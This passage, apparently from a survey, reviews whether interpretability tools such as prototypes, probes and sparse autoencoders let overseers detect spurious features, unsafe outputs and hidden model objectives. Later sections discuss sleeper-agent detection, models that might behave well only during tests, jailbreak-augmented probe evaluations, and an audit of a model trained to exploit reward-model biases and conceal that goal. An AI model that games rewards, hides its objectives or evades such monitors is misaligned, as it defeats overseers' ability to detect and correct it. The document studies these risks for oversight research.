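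In both cases, training found a much more readable model at almost no cost. But these comparisons are between two prototype models. Someone who currently uses an ordinary model needs to know whether a prototype model can match that one, and the answer depends on ε. The logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy, so the earlier table gives the extra loss for each pair:

| Parameters and training text | Extra cross-entropy with PRISM | Fall in the correct token's probability |
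|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb | 0.094 | 9% |
| 350 million, FineWeb | 0.126 | 12% |
| 760 million, FineWeb | 0.128 | 12% |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb | 0.046 | 5% |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron | 0.144 | 13% |

If we take the ordinary model's loss as L*, an ε of 0.01 would exclude all five PRISM models, 0.1 would admit two, and 0.15 would admit all five. For comparison, increasing the ordinary model from 350 million to 760 million parameters lowered its cross-entropy by 0.097. A developer who trains the larger model to get that improvement would be unlikely to treat an increase of 0.128 as negligible.

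These gaps don't refute Rudin's argument, because a better prototype model might exist that nobody has found. The later FineWeb run shows that results can improve. But Rudin's argument is about which models exist, and an overseer can only use a model that somebody has trained. Readable models may be harder to find in a larger family of models, even if there are many of them.

Prototypes also describe only part of the computation in ProtoFM, DisParQ and PRISM, so even if these models matched the accuracy of ordinary ones, that would not show that a fully understandable model, like Rudin's three rules for predicting rearrest, could do as well. The results support the narrower claim that developers can make part of a network easier to inspect and sometimes lose very little accuracy.

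### The cost of leaving the model unchanged

Post hoc prototypes avoid the loss of accuracy because the original model still makes the predictions. Turbé and colleagues note this advantage, but add that critics often find the explanations unfaithful. An unfaithful explanation can mislead someone who uses it to predict what the model will do.

Ley and colleagues measured something close to this loss of accuracy. They took an ordinary model and PRISM, both trained on children's stories, and trained sparse autoencoders on their final embeddings. They then had each model predict from the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original embeddings. Cross-entropy rose by 0.470 in the ordinary model and by 0.262 in PRISM, so the correct token's probability fell by factors of about 1.6 and 1.3. The ordinary model loses nothing while it uses its own embeddings, but someone who saw only the directions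 the autoencoder found would miss information that affects its predictions, and would miss more than with PRISM.

Ley and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added prototypes to a finished model. The version that kept the main network entirely fixed had a cross-entropy of 1.227, compared with 1.251 for PRISM trained from scratch. PRISM predicted about 2% worse, but its prototypes were much closer to real text. Part of that 2% may come from the extra training the finished model received when the prototypes were added. When Ley and colleagues also trained a small extra layer, cross-entropy rose to about 1.249, nearly the same as PRISM's, and the prototypes were still much further from real text.

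Developers could make built-in and post hoc explanations easier to compare by reporting two accuracy figures, one for the whole model and one for predictions made from the explanation alone. For ProtoPNet, the two are identical if the explanation includes every prototype score and weight. Developers would get the second figure for PRISM by removing the residual, and for a sparse autoencoder by using its reconstruction. If the first figure were high and the second low, the model would predict well, but the explanation overseers read would leave out much of what determines its predictions.

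## Whether overseers can find a category that is wrong

Researchers test whether explanations would reveal a wrong category by deliberately creating one. They add a spurious feature to the training examples of a class, train a model on the altered data and confirm that it relies on the feature. Then they show people the explanations and see whether anyone notices the problem.

The check for reliance matters because a model may ignore the planted feature, which leaves nothing to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained models to sort X-rays by age group. To measure reliance, they took X-rays without a tag that a model had assigned to other age groups, added the tag and calculated:

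spurious score = X-rays that move into the pre-puberty group / X-rays tested

If 90 out of 100 X-rays move, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues count a model as spurious if it scores above 0.85, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every feature they planted.

The results also depend on what people know beforehand. Someone who has heard about the tag only has to recognise it in an explanation. An overseer with a new model doesn't know whether it has a fault, or whether the fault would involve a tag or a type of scanner, so experiments that describe the fault in advance probably overstate how well overseers would do.

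### Looking for a fault described in advance

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, tested whether people could find and remove spurious prototypes from a ProtoPNet. They added a coloured square somewhere in every training photograph of 100 of the 200 bird species, with a different colour for each species, such as orange for the rhinoceros auklet. From many trained networks, they chose the one with the largest gap between its accuracy on training photographs and on unaltered ones. A large gap suggests heavy reliance on the squares, so this fault was probably easier to see than most.

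The researchers counted 27 of the network's 1,509 prototypes as clearly spurious, meaning that the prototype's rectangle covered only a square and its three most similar training patches also showed squares.

The researchers recruited participants online and told them to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a colour patch, as quickly as they could. Of the 51 people who finished, the researchers rejected 20, either for finding at most two of the 27 prototypes or for removing more than two that came from photographs without a square. On average, the other 31 took 33.6 minutes and removed 80.8 prototypes.

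The study excluded people who had tried and failed to find the fault, along with the careless work that paid online studies normally reject. Two in five of those who finished did not meet a low standard, even though they knew what to look for. Only four people earned the bonus for finding and correcting every error within 30 minutes.

At least two thirds of the average participant's removals were not on the researchers' list. Most of these must have come from photographs that contained a square, because of the rule for rejecting submissions. Some participants may have removed prototypes that showed part of a square and part of a bird. The list was also strict. After one participant removed all 27, the corrected network still had seven prototypes whose rectangles lay mostly on a square.

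Donnelly and colleagues compared their tool, Proto-RSet, with ProtoPDebug, which was introduced in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022). Proto-RSet finds new weights for the remaining prototypes each time someone removes one, whereas ProtoPDebug retrains the network to avoid patches that people have rejected. Both methods received the same removals from the 31 participants. The table gives averages and standard deviations, with accuracy measured on photographs without squares.

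| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Set the removed prototypes' weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Retrain the final weights with a penalty on removed prototypes | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug, and its effect on accuracy varied much less. A doctor could remove a prototype and see the new network within seconds. But the comparison starts after people have chosen what to remove, so it doesn't show which method makes faults easier to find.

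### How many prototypes to inspect

The study's participants could look through all 1,509 prototypes. An overseer with less time might inspect a random sample of 100. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, the chance that the sample contains none of the 27 spurious prototypes is:

C(1482, 100) / C(1509, 100) ≈ 0.15

The overseer would therefore miss all of the spurious prototypes about one time in six, assuming they recognised every one they saw. If they recognised a spurious prototype only half the time, they would miss all of them about 40% of the time.

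Inspecting 200 prototypes lowers the chance of missing all 27 to about 2%, if the overseer recognises any of the 27 that appear. But for a 95% chance of seeing all 27, the overseer would have to inspect all but two of the 1,509 prototypes.

Finding an orange square on an auklet may be enough to prompt an overseer to look for squares on other species. Other faults may not repeat. If the network had a single spurious prototype, perhaps for a watermark on one photographer's pictures, an overseer who checked a sample of 100 prototypes would miss it 93% of the time. The overseer could improve the odds by starting with the prototypes that contribute most to predictions, but a prototype that matters for only one species could still rank low.

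### When nobody describes the fault

Adebayo and colleagues planted either a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in images, and tested three kinds of post hoc explanation: heatmaps, concept scores and lists of influential training images. Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user illustrates with example images. The third method lists the training images that most influenced the model's result for a given input. It is the closest of the three to prototypes because it explains with real examples.

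They first compared explanations from spurious and normal models without involving people. The training examples given as explanations differed between the two models for inputs containing the planted feature. They did not differ significantly for ordinary inputs, so an overseer who never chose a tagged X-ray would have had no warning.

Even with the right input, the examples could look reassuring. Researchers sometimes judge this type of explanation by how many of the listed images belong to the same class as the input, and spurious models did better on that measure. A tagged X-ray of a young child brings up other X-rays because of the tag, but the examples seem right because they also show young children.

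In a separate experiment, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. One group received a warning about possible spurious features and the other did not. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
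|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led people to reject the spurious model conclusively without a warning, and that only concept scores did with one. Without a warning, people shown heatmaps or concept scores gave the spurious model a median rating one point lower than the normal model, which could be a weak sign that they noticed something. But people who had a warning and no explanation rated the spurious model a point higher, so a one-point difference in these medians may mean little.

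With training examples, the median was 3 in every condition. Without a warning, people who saw the examples were more doubtful about the spurious model than people who saw no explanation, but they were just as doubtful about the normal model as about the spurious one. An overseer needs an explanation that helps tell the two models apart. The result doesn't apply directly to prototypes, because these examples explain single predictions and weren't chosen to represent a category.

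Concept scores cover only the concepts that users supply, so a radiologist who tests just the wrist and the finger joints will not learn whether the model uses the tag. Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method that finds candidate concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and did not work for stripes or blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare all types of post hoc explanation on unknown spurious features, and argues that some may be effective. Such a score can show that explanations contain the information needed to detect a fault, but people might still overlook it, as they did with the wrong predictions in HIVE.

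### Describing what a group has in common

Overseers often see a group of examples without a label and have to work out what connects them. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, using tools that group a model's errors into clusters. The model detected objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli in photographs, and the researchers used its natural mistakes rather than planting errors.

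Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs and described where they thought the model did badly. One cluster led all three people who saw it to write that the model misses broccoli on pizza. Johnson and colleagues then collected photographs that fitted each description and calculated:

gap = accuracy on photographs of the object − accuracy on those that fit the description

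They counted a description as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. For 44 of the 180 descriptions, they could not find enough matching photographs to test. The rest gave these results:

| How the groups were formed | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, a clustering tool | 49% |
| Domino, another clustering tool | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. This result shows that well-chosen examples can help people find real weaknesses, even when nobody has said what to look for. But more than a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's clusters were wrong, and the study could not show how many weaknesses people missed.

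A description that fitted the photographs well was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of descriptions were right, compared with 61% across all the clusters from the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the tools look for errors. Suppose a model detects 70% of all trains and also 70% of trains in snow. It would miss 30 of 100 trains photographed in snow, and a tool could show the user 20 of those misses. "Trains in snow" would describe every picture, even though the model is no worse at detecting trains in snow than trains in general.

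People also disagreed about what they saw. The three people who looked at each cluster all gave equivalent descriptions in only 25% of cases, and all gave different ones in 30%. An organisation that relies on a single reviewer's label could therefore miss other plausible readings. It could instead have several reviewers propose descriptions and test each one on new photographs, including some that the model handles correctly.

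Models can also write the descriptions. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) does this for classifiers that recognise sounds. The method finds the moments in a recording that most affect the prediction and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a language model looks for concepts that recur across 30 recordings of a class. The method keeps a concept if at least three of the six models produced it.

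To test this, Bolaños and colleagues trained classifiers on recordings in which one sound always accompanied another, such as laughter with applause. They also trained control classifiers on recordings without the accompanying sound. Four of the five classifiers trained on paired sounds did significantly worse when the second sound was absent, which indicates that they had learned a shortcut:

| Sound to recognise | Accompanying sound | Shortcut learned | Relevant concept found |
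|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | laughter | yes | laughter |
| Car | male speech | yes | male speech |
| Liquid | female speech | yes | speaking |
| Bird | wind | yes | only "continuous sound" |
| Dog | clock | no | none |

The method clearly exposed three of the four learned shortcuts, and none of the accompanying sounds appeared in the lists for the control classifiers. One of the six audio-language models produced the expected concept for wind, but the rule requiring agreement between three models filtered it out. Such a rule removes some mistaken descriptions but can also remove correct ones.

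Bolaños and colleagues scored the lists against shortcuts they already knew about. An overseer without that knowledge would have to decide which concepts were suspicious. The control classifier's concepts for applause were "beep", "applause", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The "explosion" was actually a burst of applause, and the "beep" probably came from music that the method had cut into short pieces. Someone checking this list could spend time investigating a sound that was never in the recordings. Listening to the selected moments would resolve some of these cases and reveal what the "continuous sound" was.

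### Splitting a category that mixes two things

An overseer may also find a prototype that is only partly wrong, such as one that matches both beaks and branches. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lets people split such a prototype in two.

The method starts with a PIP-Net model and copies the chosen prototype along with its weights. The user sorts the prototype's patches into concept A, concept B or "something else". The method then trains one copy to respond to A and the other to B, while keeping the remaining prototypes fixed. Prototypes in PIP-Net compete for each patch, so strengthening one copy's response weakens the other's.

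Michalski and colleagues tested this with 54 people, 18 for each of three collections of photographs. For each collection, a program had picked the ten prototypes whose patches seemed to form the most distinct groups.

| Photographs | Prototypes people judged inconsistent | Splits people judged an improvement | Agreement between people on the concepts | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
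| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% | 6.2 |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% | 9.8 |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% | 8.0 |

People could evidently recognise most of these mixtures and separate them in a few minutes. Agreement may have been lower on pets because some of those prototypes combined more than two concepts. The program chose the prototypes, so the study doesn't show that people would have found them among hundreds of others. Participants also rated the results of their own splits, which may have raised the ratings.

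A measure that didn't depend on these ratings also improved when the program split ten bird prototypes automatically. The average share of patches showing a prototype's most common body part rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. But on artificial birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased.

Splitting a category makes it easier to describe but doesn't make it correct. A prototype that shows only branches is consistent, but it is still poor evidence for a species of bird. Once the branches have their own prototype, though, an overseer can remove it and keep the one that shows beaks.

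### What removing a prototype guarantees

Setting a prototype's weights to zero stops its score from affecting a ProtoPNet's prediction, but the feature it showed may still affect the prediction through other prototypes.

Proto-RSet illustrates how this can happen. It keeps the embeddings and prototypes fixed and works with the Rashomon set of final weights w, those whose training loss stays below a limit, θ. Around the best weights, w*, it approximates the loss as:

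L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

The matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights change. To remove a prototype, the program sets its weight to zero and checks whether any values of the other weights keep the loss within the limit. In the study with coloured squares, the limit was 20% above the lowest loss. If the lowest loss were 0.50, the program would allow any removal that kept the loss at 0.60 or less.

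If two prototypes of one species always have the same scores, the program can remove one and add its weight to the other without changing any prediction. When both respond to an orange square, the network still relies on the square as much as before. In an example from Donnelly and colleagues, removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. They describe the remaining prototype as fairly different, so it may have supplied other evidence, but a person would have to check whether it did.

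The limit is also a problem because it is based on the training data. In the bird study, the squares predicted species very well in the training photographs, so removing them raised the loss even if it made the network more sensible. Donnelly and colleagues therefore used a looser limit there. A strict limit could prevent overseers from removing the spurious feature on which the network relies most.

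A skin cancer example shows how hard it can be to interpret Proto-RSet's refusal to remove a prototype. Ten of a network's 21 prototypes ignored the lesion or repeated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet reported that the tenth was essential, and accuracy fell to 57.9% when it was removed anyway. The warning was correct about the loss of accuracy, but it could not show whether the prototype contained real medical evidence or a spurious feature that also occurred in the test images.

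ProtoPDebug changes the embeddings as well as the final weights. When a user rejects a patch, the program adds it to a list of forbidden patches, f, and retrains the network with an extra penalty:

forgetting loss = average over classes of the highest similarity between any prototype p of the class and any forbidden patch f

Similarity here means ProtoPNet's usual similarity score. The penalty discourages the network from relearning the same prototype, which deleting the prototype before retraining would not do. An optional second term rewards prototypes for staying close to patches the user has approved.

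In one of Bontempelli and colleagues' tests, the training photographs for three of five bird species contained coloured squares. After receiving one example of each square, ProtoPDebug did about as well on clean photographs as a network trained without the squares. This is good evidence that a correction can remove a simple, visible feature. A method that uses outlines of the relevant pixels did worse, even with outlines for every training photograph.

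Getting the network to ignore natural backgrounds took more work. For another five species, the first prototypes included branches and sky. After the user rejected the branches for one species, the network learned a prototype for a chain instead, which the user also had to reject. After the corrections, the share of prototype activation that fell on the bird had risen from 0.68 to 0.88. The average F1 score, which combines the share of a class's cases that the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class, rose from 0.56 to 0.62.

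Bontempelli and colleagues also corrected a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its F1 score on images from other collections rose from 0.26 to 0.54. Because the test images came from a different source than the training data, this is stronger evidence that the network relied less on quirks of that data. The final score is still low. If it refers to positive cases, labeling every test X-ray positive would give 0.51.

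Donnelly and colleagues found that ProtoPDebug's corrections were sometimes incomplete. When they applied the removals chosen by the participant who had found all 27 spurious prototypes, ProtoPDebug produced a network with 21 prototypes that still lay mostly on squares, compared with seven for Proto-RSet.

A network could use the squares even if none of its prototypes visibly contains one. Bontempelli and colleagues rightly argue that a spurious feature affects a ProtoPNet's output only if a prototype responds to it, but a prototype can respond to something outside its rectangle, or to something people can't see, such as image compression. Removing neurons from the melanoma network likewise did not end its sensitivity to red skin.

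Neither Proto-RSet's small change in accuracy nor its list of remaining prototypes can rule this out. A more direct test would be to add orange squares to new photographs of other birds and calculate the spurious score before and after the correction. If the corrected network still classifies gulls with orange squares as auklets, it has kept the fault. An overseer can run this test only for a feature that someone already suspects.

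## Whether prototypes expose safety-relevant categories in language models

The most important categories for overseers of language models are harmful requests, unsafe answers, deception, and inputs that the model treats as tests. The last category matters because a model that can tell tests from ordinary use might behave well only during tests.

Safety-relevant categories are harder to check than bird species. An ornithologist can usually tell which species a photograph shows, but people disagree about whether a question about picking locks is harmful. Confirmed examples of deception are scarce, because confirming one requires showing that the model gave a false answer while representing the true one. Safety is also hard to separate from topic. Advice on a safe dose of a painkiller shares most of its words with advice on taking an overdose, so a prototype that seems to stand for unsafe answers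 may instead stand for answers about drugs.

### Similarity to the average safe answer

A simple way to build a safety prototype is to embed many answers that people have judged safe and average the embeddings. A new answer's score is its cosine similarity to that average. The method is attractive because it needs no unsafe examples, which can be expensive or sensitive to collect. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests this score, which other researchers had proposed for detecting sleeper agents (models that behave normally until a trigger sets off hidden behaviour).

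Each embedding z has length 1, and the average safe embedding is μₛ. The score is:

score(z) = z · μₛ / ‖μₛ‖

Suppose the average safe answer is (0.8, 0.1) and the average unsafe answer is (0.9, −0.1), where the first number might reflect the topic and the second how safe the answer is. An answer's "similarity to safe" score is its dot product with the safe average, divided by the length of that average (√0.65 ≈ 0.806). Safe answers then score 0.65/0.806 ≈ 0.81 on average, and unsafe answers score 0.71/0.806 ≈ 0.88. Unsafe answers score higher because they lie further along the first direction, which both groups share.

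Scoring along the difference between the two averages fixes this. The difference is (−0.1, 0.2), and scoring along it gives safe answers an average of −0.06 and unsafe answers an average of −0.11. The gap of 0.05 is the squared length of the difference, so it can never be negative. But calculating the difference requires some information about unsafe answers.

Kadadekar proves that more safe examples would not help. The proof uses two sets of unsafe answers that are both compatible with the same safe ones. In the first, 85% of unsafe embeddings point exactly along the safe average and 15% point the opposite way, so their average score is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. In the second, the split is 95% to 5% and the average score is 0.90. Safe answers score 0.81 in both cases, above the first set's average and below the second's. Someone who saw only the safe answers could not tell which case applied.

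The proof shows that the score can fail, and the experiments test how often it does. Kadadekar compared safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts in two collections with human safety labels, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. As an extra check, Kadadekar used a third collection, Aegis, in which a jury of language models had labeled the answers, and the safe and unsafe answers were not matched by prompt.

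The table shows the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ranges cover four ways of producing the embeddings, two with sentence encoders and two with small language models.

| Method | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average safe answer | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
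| Length of the answer | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of writing style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Difference between safe and unsafe averages | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Linear classifier trained on both classes | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

On the human-labeled collections, the safe prototype performs near chance, with AUCs between 0.457 and 0.545. A classifier based only on style, such as length and punctuation, does better on every collection. The embeddings do contain information about safety, because the difference between the averages reaches AUCs of 0.588 to 0.738 on the same answers.

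Reversing the score would improve the results on Aegis, where unsafe answers usually score higher, but worsen them on BeaverTails. A developer would need labeled unsafe answers to know whether to reverse it, and the method was supposed to work without them.

An overseer who looked at the prototype would probably not notice that unsafe answers score higher, because the answer closest to the safe average may be a good example of a safe answer.

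### What the better score can and can't do

A filter needs a threshold as well as a ranking. Kadadekar chose thresholds that would let through about 5% of unsafe answers. With one of the sentence encoders, a filter using the difference between averages accepted 17.0% of safe answers on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 6.1% for one using the safe prototype. This is a clear improvement, but rejecting 83% of safe answers would make a chatbot unusable. The highest acceptance rate for safe answers with any encoder and collection was 29.1%. Kadadekar therefore recommends the score only as a diagnostic.

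Tests that don't control for the prompt can make such scores look much better. Kadadekar trained a two-prototype score on the prompts alone. On the full collections, it reached an AUC of 0.679 to 0.731 on BeaverTails and 0.741 to 0.831 on PKU-SafeRLHF, because some prompts get unsafe answers more often than others. When every prompt had both a safe and an unsafe answer, the AUC fell to between 0.522 and 0.548 on BeaverTails and to exactly 0.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A detector tested on the full collections could therefore appear to recognise unsafe answers when it had only learned which topics are risky. Aegis has this problem too, so its higher scores in the table may partly reflect topic.

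Developers might hope to replace the unsafe examples with a large sample of unlabeled answers. If a share πᵤ of the sample is unsafe and its average is μₘ, then:

μₛ − μₘ = πᵤ(μₛ − μᵤ)

The vector points in the same direction as before, but its length depends on the share of unsafe answers in the sample. In the earlier example, a sample that is half unsafe gives (−0.05, 0.1). A sample that is 5% unsafe gives (−0.005, 0.01), and a sampling error of 0.02 in the second number could reverse its sign.

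The experiments match this. On PKU-SafeRLHF, an unlabeled sample that was about half unsafe gave an AUC of 0.623–0.668. When the unsafe share was reduced to 5%, the AUC fell to 0.483–0.533. Using 634 labeled unsafe answers instead gave an AUC of 0.625–0.693. Unsafe answers are probably rare in the records of a well-behaved chatbot, so a few hundred labeled examples would be more useful than a very large unlabeled sample.

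Kadadekar's study focuses on a narrow method, which uses cosine similarity to compare answers with an average of safe examples. It does not rule out other methods that learn only from safe examples, such as ones that also model how much those examples vary. All the answers were in English, and the tests did not include deliberate attacks. The categories came from the people and models who labeled the answers, so the results show how well embeddings match those labels, not which categories a language model has learned.

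### Prototypes of both safe and harmful requests

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, use prototypes of harmful and safe requests to moderate requests before a model answers them. They run labeled requests through a language model and record its embedding of the last token at each layer. Each prototype is the average of the embeddings for one class. They assign a new request to the class whose prototype is closer.

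The method measures closeness by Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much requests vary in each direction:

d(h, μ) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here h is the new request's embedding, μ is a prototype and Σ describes the variation. Suppose the safe prototype is (0, 0) and the harmful one is (4, 1). The first number reflects how much a request concerns weapons and has a standard deviation of 4. The second reflects harmful intent and has a standard deviation of 0.5. A question about the history of artillery might be at (3, 0). The method would flag this question if it used ordinary distance, which is 3 to the safe prototype and about 1.4 to the harmful one. With Mahalanobis distance, those values become 0.75 and about 2, so the method would let the question through.

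The choice of distance measure had a large effect. With one Llama model, the average F1 score over eight test collections was 77.2 with ordinary distance in the last layer, 86.3 with Mahalanobis distance, and 88.3 when Chrabąszcz and colleagues combined several layers. Their best version, built on the OLMo2 model, scored 90.2, compared with 88.9 for the best of five separate moderation models. The prototypes add almost no computation because the language model has to calculate the embeddings anyway. About 1,000 labeled requests were enough for competitive results.

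In another test, a Mistral model refused every request the method flagged. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from 78.3% to 15.9%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.9% to 6.2%.

These results are much better than Kadadekar's, but the tasks differ. Chrabąszcz and colleagues classify requests, and a request's topic is often part of what makes it harmful. Kadadekar compares answers to the same prompt, so topic can't help. Scores also vary widely between test collections, with the Llama version scoring 99.6 on one and 69.2 on another. The collections may use different definitions of "harmful" as well as differ in difficulty.

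The method gives an overseer little to look at. Each prototype is an average of many embeddings and need not correspond to any real request. A person could look up the request closest to the harmful prototype, but that would not show which directions the Mahalanobis distance emphasises. The formula can be simplified to make this clear. Because both classes share the same Σ, the difference between the two squared distances is:

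d(h, μ_safe)² − d(h, μ_harmful)² = 2hᵀΣ⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_safe) + constant

At each layer, then, which prototype is closer depends only on how far the request lies along one direction. The method is a linear classifier that uses prototypes to calculate its weights.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

If one direction is enough to detect harmful requests, a sparse autoencoder might find it, and people could then label it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by comparing autoencoder directions with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results. People train a probe on labeled examples of a category they have chosen, whereas an autoencoder finds its directions without labels.

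The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues made the task difficult by adding jailbreaks, which are text designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. They also added harmless instructions, such as counting the words, to requests that looked harmful. The final test used different data sets and jailbreaks from those in training.

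The linear probe handled unfamiliar requests better than the autoencoder did. The probe was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks, while the best single autoencoder direction did worse. Combining five or more directions closed most of the gap. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations also helped, but it still didn't match the probe. The researchers had expected the autoencoder to have an advantage, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful directions has less opportunity to learn spurious features.

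Smith and colleagues offer more than one explanation. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the probe combines many concepts and the autoencoder is working as intended. Or the model may have such a concept, and the autoencoder failed to find it. Either way, an overseer who searched the labels for "harmful request" would get an incomplete result. The team has since given less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders.

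The directions helped Smith and colleagues find faults in their data. The harmful and harmless training requests differed in formatting, for example in how often they ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before the comparison. This helped the probe, which might otherwise have relied on the formatting. But the team thinks they could have found the differences without an autoencoder, given more time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could identify spurious correlations and poor-quality data about as well as autoencoders could.

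Marks, an Anthropic researcher who commented on the DeepMind post, disputes what the comparison shows. He argues that even an autoencoder that described a model's concepts perfectly might not produce a classifier that generalises better. A probe also starts with a category that people have chosen. For example, a model might group requests by whether they would embarrass its developer, which usually coincides with whether they are harmful. A probe trained on people's labels could then detect harmful requests accurately without revealing that the model uses a different category.

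Marks sees the most value in cases where nobody can collect the right labeled examples. A model might answer with what it represents as true or with what it predicts people believe. These answers are the same whenever people are right, and when people are wrong, they may mislabel the examples. A probe trained on such labels could learn to detect either one. In principle, a person could tell the two apart by looking at the model's internal directions, but the DeepMind experiment did not test this.

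### Suppressing sexual content in PRISM

Ley and colleagues used PRISM's prototypes to remove a category from a model's output. They compared the tokens each prototype favours with a list of sexual and explicit keywords, which flagged 86 of 16,384 prototypes. While the model generated text, they changed the logits:

new logits = ℓ + α Σ aᵢWpᵢ

The sum covers the flagged prototypes, and α was −5. A value of −1 would cancel an active prototype's contribution, so −5 reverses its sign. If a prototype would have added 2 to a token's logit, the change subtracts 10, leaving a net contribution of −8. According to the paper's appendix, suppression also takes account of flagged prototypes that were not active.

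A second language model scored 50,000 pairs of texts, generated with and without suppression, for sexual content on a scale from 0 to 2. A score of 0 means little or none, 1 means restrained discussion, such as a clinical or policy text, and 2 means a concrete sexual situation or explicit depiction. The average score fell from 0.668 without suppression to 0.154 with it.

| Score without suppression | Number of texts | Scored 0 with suppression |
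|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,170 | 15,110 (88%) |
| 1 | 32,275 | 26,754 (83%) |
| 2 | 555 | 475 (86%) |

None of the 555 texts in the last row still scored 2 after suppression, but these texts account for only about 4% of the fall in the average. Most of the fall came from texts that had discussed sexuality in a restrained way, which a model used for health advice should usually still produce. In the first row, 12% of the texts had some sexual content only after suppression, possibly because changing any token can change what follows.

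The method's reach is partly due to the keyword list Ley and colleagues used to find the prototypes. One flagged prototype is labelled "Explorations of gender and sexuality" and favours tokens such as "woman", "girl", "male" and "transgender". Ley and colleagues acknowledge that the list produced false positives like this and leave stricter filtering to future work.

Average text quality hardly changed, from 1.010 to 1.003 on another scale from 0 to 2. Quality was already mediocre without suppression, since a score of 1 means that a text is understandable but has problems such as awkward phrasing. The score measures readability, not whether a text stays on subject. In one printed example, the text generated with suppression moved from pornography to Japanese characters and then to the economic crisis. A stronger setting of −20 removed nearly all sexual content but made the text much worse.

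The experiment shows that a small group of prototypes can strongly affect what a model writes about, but not that those prototypes contain the model's category of sexual content. Because a prototype always favours the same tokens, subtracting its contribution works partly like a penalty on a list of words. Ley and colleagues stress that they did not ban any words, but they report no comparison with simply lowering the logits of the keywords. If lowering those logits worked just as well, the prototypes would have added little.

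A keyword search can find only categories that somebody already suspects and that have their own vocabulary. It would miss a prototype that favours innocent words used as euphemisms. Deception is harder to find because a false statement, such as "The payment went through", can use exactly the same words as a true one. No list of keywords would therefore lead an overseer to a prototype for lying.

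### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. They also trained the language model not to reveal this objective. Separate teams, who weren't told what to look for, then used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data to try to find out what was wrong with it.

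Three of the four teams succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, their success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. Because only one team lacked the data, the experiment can't establish how much of the difference came from it. But the result suggests that outside auditors who can't see the training data may be at a serious disadvantage.

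Sparse autoencoders initially looked like one of the best tools for this audit. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, had turned out to be a good alternative. He concluded that he and his colleagues had underestimated how easy it is to understand training data without interpretability tools. The directions and their examples could still have helped the teams, but a simpler search could provide much of the same help.

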